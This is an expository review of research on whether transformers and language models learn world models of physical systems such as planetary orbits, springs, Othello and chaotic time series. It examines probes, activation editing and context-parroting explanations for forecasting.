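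The search gave a different formula for each of five "galaxies", and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each galaxy was a random sample of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so it can't have had a different law for each one. When no short formula fits the predictions, a search will return whichever bad formula fits the sample best. The five formulas are good evidence that the forces the network predicts follow no simple law, but not that it switches between laws.

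The strength test also depends on the planet's mass, which the orbits hardly reveal. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The control program received the masses, while the network had to rely on two labelled points from each test system. Two other results show that this missing information can't fully explain the network's failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the planet's mass, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

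### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one function of the state, and a network might represent the state well but happen to find force difficult. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test. A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to pick some rules over others when a few examples leave many rules open. The *inductive bias probe* checks whether a network picks rules that depend on the true state. It has five steps:

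1. Choose a world model, meaning a function φ that gives the state φ(x) reached by each sequence x.
2. Make a small dataset D in which the answer depends only on the state. If there are finitely many states, flip a coin to give each one the answer 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on D. Call the resulting predictor m_D.
4. Record its answers for sequences outside D, then repeat the process with new coin flips. The experiments used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
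5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the datasets.

The examples don't determine the right answer for a state that is missing from D, so the probe measures consistency instead of accuracy. It gives two scores:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB is high if the network *respects* the state, giving the same answer for sequences in the same state, and D-IB is high if it *distinguishes* between states.

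One of the researchers' test systems, the "lattice", is a line of up to five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays (S). The sequences RL and SS both end at position 1, while RS ends at position 2. A network that generalises from the position gives RL and SS the same answer in every dataset, and gives RL and RS the same answer in about half of them, because two coin flips agree half the time. A network that always answers 0 also gives matching answers to sequences that end at the same position, but it never distinguishes between positions. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

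Orbital states are continuous, so two orbits almost never share one exactly. For orbits, the answers in each dataset are a linear function of the planet's state, and the probe measures how far apart the predictions for two sequences usually are:

Î(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²].

The researchers compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a small model that learns each dataset from the true state. If the network generalised from the state, its predictions would be close for pairs where the oracle's are close. Instead, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

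The coherence tests on the Manhattan networks examine the predictions a network already makes, while this probe examines what the network learns next, so a network can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

### Lattices, Othello and legal next moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to five types of network trained on the lattice and on Othello. All five chose a legal next token every time on the five-position lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table lists R-IB first and D-IB second, and its last column is for networks that started the probe with random weights.

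| Network | Lattice, five positions | Othello | Othello, no earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

On the lattice, scores fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer did worse than the recurrent networks. In Othello, the transformer trained on 20 million games scored no better than one with random weights.

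That comparison makes the Othello scores hard to accept as a measure of what the transformer has learned about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to report which colour had more discs, the one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on games had evidently given the network useful information about the board that the probe did not detect.

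Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores do better on tasks like this one. They summarise each network's scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks, but leave out the signs. Recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation comes from the RNN with random weights. Its ratio is about 23, roughly five times the next highest, and it was among the worst on every task. The correlations therefore don't support the claim that the probe predicts which networks will adapt well.

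There is better evidence for the researchers' explanation of the low scores, which is that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. To test this, they split D-IB by whether the two states in a pair allow the same moves. For pairs of different Othello boards with the same legal moves, the transformer scored 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. On the lattice, where the three middle positions all allow every token, the scores were 0.63 and 0.71. The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

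They also fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole Othello board. The board it produced often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

The grouping is only partial, since a score of 0.46 is well above 0, and it could occur even in a network that represents the board. The last layers of a next-move predictor have to represent the legal moves, and a network that must learn a new task from 100 examples may reuse what is most prominent there. The editing experiments on Othello networks found the board in the middle layers and showed that the networks use it. Hua and colleagues likewise found that two vocabularies could share a board representation even when new learning in one didn't carry over to the other. A low score on the inductive bias probe shows that new learning does not build on the state, which matters for fine-tuning, but the network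 may still use the state for its original predictions.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning itself causes the failure. They repeated the orbital experiment and compared the network's activations before and after it learned to output forces. The activations in the deep layers changed drastically. The fine-tuned network had dropped quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and relied on constants such as mass.

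They then froze the network's weights and trained a linear probe on its activations. On systems outside the training range, the probe recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

If this result is right, the orbital network did contain information about forces, and the nonsensical formulas describe the network after fine-tuning had damaged it. However, the probe doesn't show that the network uses this information to predict positions. The failed fine-tuning also still matters, because a scientist who fine-tunes such a network in the ordinary way will get inaccurate force predictions.

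### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu and colleagues look for the cause in the network's input, where it receives coordinates. The 7,000 bins start out with unrelated vectors, and they tested how well training had put these in order. They searched the embedding table of the trained network that Vafa's team had released for the direction that best matched the true coordinate. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y, compared with 1 for a perfect linear map of space.

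An R² of 0.86 means the typical error is √0.14 ≈ 0.37 times the spread of the coordinates. If the fit counts all 7,000 bins equally, the spread is about 29 AU and the typical error about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using these directions, it broke up into four clumps of points. They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance, which depends on position.

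The poor map in the embeddings is better evidence that binning made a simple solution harder to find than that it made one impossible. A network that located planets only to within 11 AU could not predict their next positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must recover position far more precisely than a linear reading of the embeddings does. This is possible because each bin has a unique vector, and an MLP can learn to handle each one separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map nonlinearly, and if the frozen-weight probe of Internò and colleagues works as they report, the deeper layers contain usable information about distance.

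### How much data a finer grid needs

To find out when a good map emerges, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a simpler system, a point that moves back and forth along a line in a sine wave. They cut the line into V bins and varied both V and the number of training tokens D. With 64 to 1,024 bins and 64 to 1,024 trajectories of 100 points each, the quality of the map closely followed

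1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

More data improves the map, and more bins make it worse. Suppose a researcher goes from 64 bins to 1,024 to get more precise positions. V grows by a factor of 16, so V^(1.33) grows by 16^(1.33) ≈ 40. To keep the same map quality, D^(1.15) has to grow by the same factor, so the amount of data must grow by

16^(1.33/1.15) ≈ 25.

The finer grid therefore needs more data per bin as well as more data overall.

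The formula can't be extended to the orbital network. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives 1 − R² ≈ 0.0000001, an almost perfect map, but the measured value is 0.14. When the researchers trained sine-wave networks with 7,000 bins on up to 100 million tokens, the improvement slowed markedly at the largest sizes, which may explain why the extrapolation fails. Planetary data also differ from sine waves in having two coordinates, two time intervals and many bodies.

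Longer embedding vectors hardly helped. In the small experiments, the map stopped improving once the vectors had about eight numbers. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 numbers to 768 made little difference or made the map worse. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more. But 128 bins across 100 AU would each be 0.78 AU wide, so Earth's orbit would fit into about three bins along each axis. For any given amount of data, the best number of bins balances the quality of the map against the precision of the positions.

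### Continuous coordinates and noisy training

A researcher can avoid this choice by feeding the coordinates to the network as numbers and having it output numbers, so that 1.01 and 1.02 start out close together. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better.

Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network generates a long orbit, it feeds each predicted position back in as input. A small error makes the next input slightly unlike anything in the training data, which causes a larger error, and the planet may eventually fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Bins limit this accumulation because each prediction is restricted to one of a fixed set of positions.

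Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target:

loss = Σᵢ |**r**ᵢ₊₁ − f(**r**ᵢ + σ**ε**ᵢ, …, **r**₀ + σ**ε**₀)|²,

where each **ε** is a fresh random vector and σ sets the amount of noise. The network learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs, which is what it will have to do when it generates an orbit itself. A moderate amount of noise (σ = 0.1, for orbits with semi-major axes between 0.5 and 2) worked best.

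Binned and continuous coordinates were compared on simulated elliptical orbits around a single sun. Each network read 50 positions and generated the next 50. With the best number of bins and the best amount of noise added to the continuous coordinates, the continuous version gave smaller errors at every training set size. Without noise, it could do worse than bins on large training sets, which fits the earlier result with 20 billion tokens.

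In the abstract of the ICML conference version, Liu and colleagues state that spatial smoothness is required to learn any world model. These experiments show only that it helps a great deal. Othello networks also start with unrelated vectors and still learn the layout of the board, though they have only 60 tokens to arrange, while the orbital network had 7,000 for each axis.

### Two past positions or a hundred

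Even with continuous coordinates, a network given all past positions in the orbit did not represent forces precisely. Liu and colleagues then limited how many past positions the network could use, to as few as the two that Newton's law requires. The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probes for the force (its strength and components) and for the ellipse (its size, its shape and a vector along its long axis).

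| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At an R² of 0.9, a probe's typical error is about 32% of the spread in the quantity it estimates, and at 0.999 it is about 3%. As the researchers increased the number of visible positions from 2 to 100, the probes gradually got worse at finding the force and better at finding the ellipse. They call the two extremes Newtonian and Keplerian world models. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two.

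A linear probe could score highly for force even if the network never computed a force to make its prediction. The approximation given earlier for short time steps makes the force per unit mass roughly proportional to **r**(t + Δt) − 2**r**(t) + **r**(t − Δt). The two-position network receives two of these positions and predicts the third, so if all three are present in its activations, a linear probe can combine them to get the components of the force. This may not account for the whole score, because the approximation is rough close to the sun, where the force is largest, and the strength of the force is not a linear function of the positions. There would be clearer evidence that the network uses Newton's method if the force appeared in an earlier layer than the predicted position and editing the force changed the prediction.

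The two-position network also had an easier task than the one Vafa's team set. Every orbit in its training data went around a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. A network can't infer that mass from two positions, because the same position and velocity lead to different orbits around a light star and a heavy one. It could not predict those orbits accurately, so limiting the context does not fully fix the original failure. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the force fine-tuning or the inductive bias probe on their networks.

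### Whether the ellipse is a false model

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that the Keplerian network has a valid world model. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and different models may predict the same events equally well.

For a single planet around a fixed sun, the two descriptions contain the same information. If the planet is at distance r and moves at speed v, the semi-major axis of its ellipse (half its longest width) is

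a = 1 / (2/r − v²/GM).

The position and velocity also determine the rest of the ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and the direction of travel determine the velocity. A network that represents the ellipse and the current position therefore represents the full state. If it also moves the planet along the ellipse at the right speed, it follows the transition rule and meets the definition of a world model for these orbits. Calling that model false because it lacks forces would repeat the mistake of looking only for black and white discs in a network that represents "mine" and "yours".

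The two methods give different predictions when the orbit changes partway through a sequence. A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun with GM = 1 has a speed of 1. Suppose a collision halfway through the sequence makes it 15% faster without changing its direction. Then v² is about 4/3, so the new ellipse has a semi-major axis of about 1/(2 − 4/3) = 1.5, and the planet will reach a distance of about 2 from the sun. Both orbits are within the range of the training data. A network that fits one ellipse to all the positions so far will mix the two orbits and predict badly, while one that computes the force from the latest positions will follow the new orbit almost at once.

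The collision tests how far a method generalises, but is a poor test of whether a network represents forces. A network given only two positions would pass even if it computed the new ellipse from them, because it has no data from the old orbit. A network given a hundred might fail only because old positions were always reliable in training. Adding a second star would be a harder test, since the planet would no longer follow an ellipse. The Newtonian network would probably fail that too, because it has learned the pull of one sun at one location. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would predict situations completely outside its training data, but they did not test this.

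### Swapping in another orbit's energy

Editing the activations would show more directly which quantities the network uses. If it computes forces, adding a small Δ**F** to the represented force per unit mass should move the predicted position by about Δ**F** · Δt². If it uses the ellipse, replacing the represented semi-major axis with that of another orbit should move the prediction towards the new ellipse. The expected shift is specific in each case, so the experimenter can distinguish it from disruption caused by the edit.

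In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) made edits of this kind to networks that predict the next state of a pendulum, an electrical circuit, a planet and several other systems. They looked for conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay the same as the system moves. An orbit's energy per unit mass is −GM/2a, so it determines the semi-major axis a once the star's mass M is known.

They first trained a linear probe and took its direction u. They then ran the network on two different states, the target and the donor, and replaced the target's value along u with the donor's:

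h′ = h + u(u · h_donor − u · h).

Finally, they measured the correlation τ between the change in the network's output and the difference in energy between the two states, across many pairs. A τ near 1 means the output follows the donor's energy, and a τ near 0 means it doesn't.

For the pendulum, the probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but τ was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than one along a random direction. For the planet, R² was 0.80 and τ was −0.02. The energy could be decoded from the networks, but they did not seem to use it. This makes sense because most of them received the full current state, so they could predict the next state without computing the energy.

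When the researchers trained a new output layer on the same activations to predict an energy-related quantity, τ rose to 0.97 for the pendulum and 0.39 for the planet. They conclude that a network's training objective determines whether it uses a quantity. But the original network was frozen in this comparison, so the higher figures describe the new layer rather than how the original network predicts motion.

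The result raises doubt about whether the Keplerian network uses the ellipse, since the evidence there also comes only from probes, but it doesn't settle the question. Using the ellipse would help a network that reads a hundred noisy positions, because fitting one averages out the noise. Liao and Cao also point out that changing one direction can miss other copies of the same information. Finding out whether Liu's networks use the ellipse and the force would require running the swap on them for both.

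### A spring instead of a planet

An earlier study of a simpler system included such edits. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on a mass on a spring, which obeys

d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω₀²x = 0,

where ω₀ sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ how quickly friction slows it down. The networks received up to 65 pairs of position and velocity as continuous numbers and predicted the next pair. The frequency and the time step varied from one sequence to another, so the networks had to infer them from the earlier points.

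The researchers compared three methods that a network might use. Two of them, a linear multistep method and a Taylor expansion, are approximations that work well only for short time steps. The third is exact. Without friction, the next state is always the current one multiplied by a fixed matrix:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ cos(ω₀Δt) + (vₙ/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt),

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ cos(ω₀Δt) − ω₀xₙ sin(ω₀Δt).

This matrix is called the matrix exponential. Each method requires a different set of coefficients. The researchers tested whether a probe could find these coefficients in the activations, whether better networks encoded them better, how much of the activations the coefficients explained, and whether editing them had the expected effect.

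| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for finding the coefficients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of the activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the edit | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with values reconstructed from the coefficients alone. Beating a guess is an easy test, but the errors with the matrix exponential were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. When the researchers reconstructed the activations for a different time step or frequency, the networks' predictions changed accordingly. The other two methods may have partly succeeded only because their coefficients are related to the matrix.

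The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction. The three sets of coefficients together explained less than a quarter of the activations, and the researchers report no successful edits. Even so, a network trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. The two kinds of curve have different formulas but come from the same underlying equation, so the network was probably not just fitting the kind of curve it had seen.

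The frictionless networks don't fit neatly into Liu's two categories. Like the Keplerian network, they had access to a long history, but they seem to have used it to infer the transition rule and then applied that rule to the latest state. A network trained on stars of different masses could similarly estimate the star's mass from the whole orbit, then compute the force from the latest positions. Replacing that estimate with the mass of another star would test for this, because the predicted acceleration should change in proportion.

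## Forecasting physical systems from strings of digits

The orbit and spring networks learned from simulations of the systems they had to predict, but a general language model can forecast a physical system without that training. A researcher writes a series of measurements as text, and the model continues it. If the forecast is good, the model may have worked out the system's transition rule from the numbers in the prompt, or it may have found a similar stretch earlier and copied what came next.

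### One token per digit

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, gave GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 nothing but numbers. They rescaled each series, fixed the number of decimal places, dropped the decimal points and put a comma between time steps. With two decimal places, the values 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become

`1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0`

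Spaces are added between digits because GPT-3's tokeniser splits numbers unevenly. It splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change where every split falls. Adding a space after every digit makes each digit a separate token. LLaMA-2's tokeniser already separates digits, so spaces only make the sequence longer and less like ordinary text. On a series of Australian wine figures, the spaces improved GPT-3's forecasts and made LLaMA-2's worse.

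Among later models, Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split numbers into digits.

A model that writes digits one at a time also gives a probability distribution over numbers. Suppose that the next value lies between 0 and 1, that the model writes two decimal places, and that it gives these made-up probabilities:

| First digit | Second digit | Range | Probability | Density |
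|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (0.60) | 8 (0.25) | 0.48–0.49 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 4 (0.60) | 9 (0.75) | 0.49–0.50 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 5 (0.40) | 0 (0.75) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 5 (0.40) | 1 (0.25) | 0.51–0.52 | 0.10 | 10 |

The probability of a range is the product of the probabilities of its two digits. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.01, gives the density. In general, n digits in base B divide the interval into Bⁿ ranges, and a range with probability p has density p · Bⁿ.

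The orbital network's 7,000 bins all began with unrelated vectors. When numbers are written as digits, 0.48 and 0.49 share a "4", but 0.49 and 0.50 share no digits after the decimal point, so a model predicting a value close to 0.50 has to divide its probability correctly between "4" and "5" as the first decimal digit. The model may determine the whole number before it writes any digits. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) found that a probe could recover the number from a model's activations before the model wrote the first digit.

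### Error that falls with context

In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), Liu, Boullé and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied the orbital network's bins) used these distributions to test LLaMA-2 on systems whose transition rules they knew. In most experiments, they gave the 13-billion-parameter model a series of about 1,000 steps, with three digits per value and no instructions.

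One system was the logistic map,

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) = r xₜ(1 − xₜ),

which is chaotic at r = 3.9, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value grow exponentially. In a noisy version, a small random disturbance of standard deviation σ shifts xₜ before each step. The correct prediction is then roughly a bell curve centred on f(xₜ), with standard deviation σ|f′(xₜ)|. LLaMA-2 got the centre about right, and its predictions widened where f is steep, as they should.

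For most systems, the error fell as a power law in the number of steps in the prompt. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models can recover the transition rules behind such series. With long prompts, LLaMA-2 beat a small neural network trained on the same noisy series, although that network had the bell-curve shape built in.

For some of the systems, a model's forecasts can't show whether it has learned the rule or is copying from earlier in the string. A Markov chain jumps between a few states with fixed probabilities, so its rule is just a table of how often each state follows each other state. A model that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and copies what came next, in proportion to how often it did, reproduces the same table.

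The noisy logistic map rules out only copying from a single earlier value, which would give no spread. A model could still get roughly the right centre and spread by averaging over what followed many similar values. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two attention layers can perform this kind of soft matching.

For Brownian motion, in which a value takes random steps up and down, LLaMA-2's error stopped falling after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues explain that Brownian motion keeps reaching new values, whereas the other systems return to the same range. A model that had learned to add a random step to the current value could use every earlier step to estimate the step size, whatever the values were. The early plateau therefore suggests that LLaMA-2 relied partly on having seen similar values before. However, its predictions were still centred near the current value,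 so it wasn't simply copying earlier ones.

### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, offer copying as the simpler explanation. They had noticed that Chronos, a transformer that Amazon trained on time series cut into bins, often forecast chaotic systems by repeating part of its input. They turned this into a short program:

1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Find the earlier stretch of D values closest to them, by Euclidean distance.
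3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, and repeat it until the forecast is long enough.

With D = 2 and the series 20, 51, 88, 37, 22, 50, the program searches for the earlier pair closest to the last two values, (22, 50). That pair is (20, 51), so the program forecasts the values that followed it, 88, 37, 22, 50, and then repeats them. It has no rule for how the system moves, and its forecasts always end in a cycle.

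They tested parroting on 135 simulated chaotic systems against six models built for time series. With 512 values of context, parroting had the lowest error. Its forecasts stayed close to the true path for an average of 2.15 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.68 for Chronos and 1.07 for Google's TimesFM. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Parroting also had the lowest average error on heartbeat recordings and measurements from electronic circuits, but two of the models beat it slightly on turbulence.

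A model that loses to parroting has not made full use of its context, but it may not be copying either. TimesFM and several others failed by drifting towards the average value. The case for copying is strongest for Chronos, though it must also use other methods, because it beat the parroting program when the context was short. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested Chronos on a wave that grew and then shrank, so that the latest stretch resembled an early one from the growing part. Chronos did much worse than a variant that relied mainly on recent values.

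Zhang and Gilpin did not test any language model trained on text. They base their argument about LLaMA-2 on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Parroting extends this from one token to several.

### The slope that copying predicts

Copying also explains why error falls as a power of context length. A chaotic system keeps returning to a set of states called its attractor, which often has a fractional dimension d. The share of the attractor within a small distance ε of the current state is proportional to ε^d. Among L earlier states, the closest is therefore at a distance where L · ε^d is about 1, which gives

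ε ∝ L^(−1/d).

The one-step error of a copied forecast is proportional to ε, so both fall at the same rate. Halving the error takes four times as much context when d = 2 and 32 times when d = 5. In Zhang and Gilpin's simulations, the measured slopes followed 1/d closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

A power law like the one Liu and colleagues found is therefore not evidence that the model learned a rule, nor is it evidence of copying unless the slopes match. Zhang and Gilpin measured the slopes of their own copying program, not those of a language model, and they leave strongly random systems such as Markov chains unexplained. The Lorenz system, a simple model of convection that both teams used, is a poor choice for comparing slopes because its attractor has a dimension close to 2. Copying therefore predicts an error proportional to 1/√L, where L is the context length, and this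 is also the usual rate for estimating a rule's parameters from noisy data. Systems with higher-dimensional attractors would distinguish copying from parameter estimation.

### Copying a change instead of a value

There are methods between copying values and learning the rule. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified a forecasting model until only two parameters were left. In a version with one parameter, the next value is

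zₜ₊₁ = c′ + α(zₜ − c),

where c is the closest earlier value and c′ is the value that followed it. Suppose the current value is 50 and the closest earlier value was 48, followed by 70. With α = 0, the forecast is 70, which is parroting. With α = 1, it is 72, the current value plus the earlier change of 22. With α above 1, nearby paths move apart, as they do in chaos. Hemmer and colleagues prove that pure parroting can't produce chaotic motion. They also found that training on one-step error often pushed the model towards parroting, while training on the system's long-run behaviour did not.

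A model trained on text seems able to copy the changes between numbers in a series. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses series in which no number appears twice but the changes repeat. One contains 411, 417, 409 and later ends with 444, 450. Earlier in the series, a rise of 6 was followed by a drop of 8. The series ends with another rise of 6, so the next number should be 442. Copying the earlier number would give 409.

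Llama's average error was 4.3, which is weak evidence that it found the pattern. The changes it had to predict are between 1 and 9 in size, so a program that repeated the last number would be wrong by about 5 on average. The editing experiment is more convincing. The researchers chose 100 series that Llama had continued correctly and copied activations from them into its processing of a series containing only the number 100. Llama then gave more probability to 100 plus the earlier change. The researchers also copied the signals that direct the last token's attention. The experiment therefore shows that Llama can add a retrieved change to a new number, but not how it finds the right change.

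This method works after a shift in the whole series, where copying values would fail. It still depends on an earlier example of the right change.

### Periodic and chaotic series inside Llama

Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, examined Llama-3.2-3B as it read constant, periodic and chaotic series. They treated the tokens as points in a network and the attention between them as the strength of the connections. With enough context, periodic series produced well-connected networks, while chaotic series produced networks split into local clusters. Shuffling the values greatly weakened these differences, so the number of distinct values in each series does not fully explain them.

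The logistic map with a period of 64 is the most informative case. Its network at first resembled a chaotic one, with a tight cluster covering roughly the first 128 tokens. That is one full period, because each value takes two tokens (a number and a comma). Later stretches formed no such clusters.

The same formula generates this series and the chaotic ones, with only r changed. A model that had inferred the formula would not need the series to repeat before forecasting it, so the result fits matching against earlier values better than it fits a learned rule. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bao and colleagues did not establish that these patterns cause the forecasts.

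Other internal evidence suggests that models use physics. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs. Some of the model's activations correlated with the system's energy, which was not given in the prompt, and the correlations became stronger with longer context. Activations that tracked energy more closely also had more influence on the predicted digits, according to a gradient analysis. But the masses swing further when the system has more energy, so these activations could instead record the size of the swings, which a model could use to copy earlier ones. Unlike Liao and Cao in their pendulum study, Song and colleagues did not replace one system's energy with another's.

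### The same system in another number base

The closest experiment to a pure change of number format uses the Collatz sequence, a deterministic system from arithmetic that replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even one with n/2. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers to take an odd number and directly predict the number reached after the next run of rises and the run of falls that follows. From 7, the sequence rises through 11 and 17 to 26, then falls to 13, so the answer is 13.

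Researchers trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, yet all the networks learned the same classes of input in the same order. Each class corresponds to a particular number of rises and falls. The last binary digits of the input determine that number, even when the network receives the input in another base.

The networks for bases 15 and 17 were each right on about 82% of inputs, and one was right where the other was wrong on only 2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 30%. The structure of the problem therefore determined what the networks learned, and the base determined how much of it they learned. Each base had its own network, so the experiment doesn't test whether a single network gives the same answer in two bases.

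The base can also affect a network's internal features. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks on addition in several bases. Probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 in the base-10 networks, and by 3, 5 and 15 in the base-15 networks.

General language models treat numbers more like strings when the base is unfamiliar. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models how similar pairs of numbers were. For Llama-3.1-70B in base 10, numerical distance alone explained 78% of the variation in the answers, and the number of digit edits needed to turn one number into the other explained 11%. In base 4, the figures were 34% and 37%. A model that searches a base-4 series for similar values might therefore pick different matches than it would in base 10.

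In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), Llama 3 models predicted quantities that vary across space, and their accuracy fell when researchers described the same space with a finer grid of points. A finer grid also requires a longer answer, so the test changes the amount of work as well as the format.

### Changing the system's input

A forecaster that has learned how a system works should also predict what happens when the forces on it change. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tests this by giving models the past motion of simulated machines and the forces on them, then changing the future force and comparing the predicted change in motion with the true one.

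Chronos-2, a successor to Chronos, predicted changes in the right direction but only 33% to 80% of the correct size. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true motion and only 0.16 with the continuation of the most similar earlier stretch, so it wasn't copying that stretch. It also hadn't accurately learned the rule governing the motion. On a simple oscillator, its error was still 57% of the true change after 8,192 measurements, while a standard linear model fitted to 256 measurements had an error of 2%. A 26-minute fine-tune on simulated systems greatly reduced the problem, so the network was capable of better predictions.

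Won's result is evidence that the model partly learned the rule, but that model reads numbers directly. It is unknown whether a text-trained model would respond to a changed force in the same way.

### A test that separates copying from a rule

The logistic map allows a sharper test. At r = 3.9, its values soon settle between about 0.095 and 0.975. A researcher could fill a prompt with several runs that stay in this range, then begin a new run at 0.010. The possible methods give very different forecasts:

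| Method | Next value after 0.010 |
|---|---|
| Copy what followed the closest earlier value | 0.335 |
| Add the change that followed it | 0.250 |
| Extend a straight line through nearby points | 0.067 |
| Apply the rule | 0.039 |

Liu and colleagues decided against adding new starting values to the end of a series because the jump would make the series incorrect. Separate runs avoid this problem if the earlier runs also begin at arbitrary values.

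The parameter can change as well. Suppose the earlier runs use r = 3.8 and r = 3.9, and the last run begins 0.300, 0.756. These two values imply r = 3.6, so the next value should be 0.664. Copying from the earlier runs would give about 0.70 or 0.72. The earlier runs need to include at least two values of r, or the model cannot tell which part of the rule can vary. *Noise Titration* (2026) found that time-series models got worse when the parameters of chaotic systems drifted. This result is consistent with copying, but drift also makes the rule harder to estimate.

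Changing the number format can reveal a model that matches digits instead of values. In decimal, 0.399 and 0.400 have no digit in common after the point, but in base 8 they begin 0.3142 and 0.3146. A model that matches digits would therefore treat them as similar in base 8 but not in decimal. Passing this test is not evidence that a model uses a rule, because Zhang and Gilpin's program only compares values and still makes the same forecast in every base, apart from rounding. To tell whether a model uses a rule, matches values or matches digits, a researcher would have to combine the different formats with the new starting points. None of the experiments above does this with a text-trained model.

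A failure in the new format might only mean that the model misread the numbers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends keeping the model fixed and also asking it to reproduce its input, which would reveal such errors. The researcher should also compare densities instead of raw probabilities. A model that spread its probability evenly would give each three-digit value a probability of 1/1,000 in decimal and 1/512 in base 8, but a density of 1 in both.
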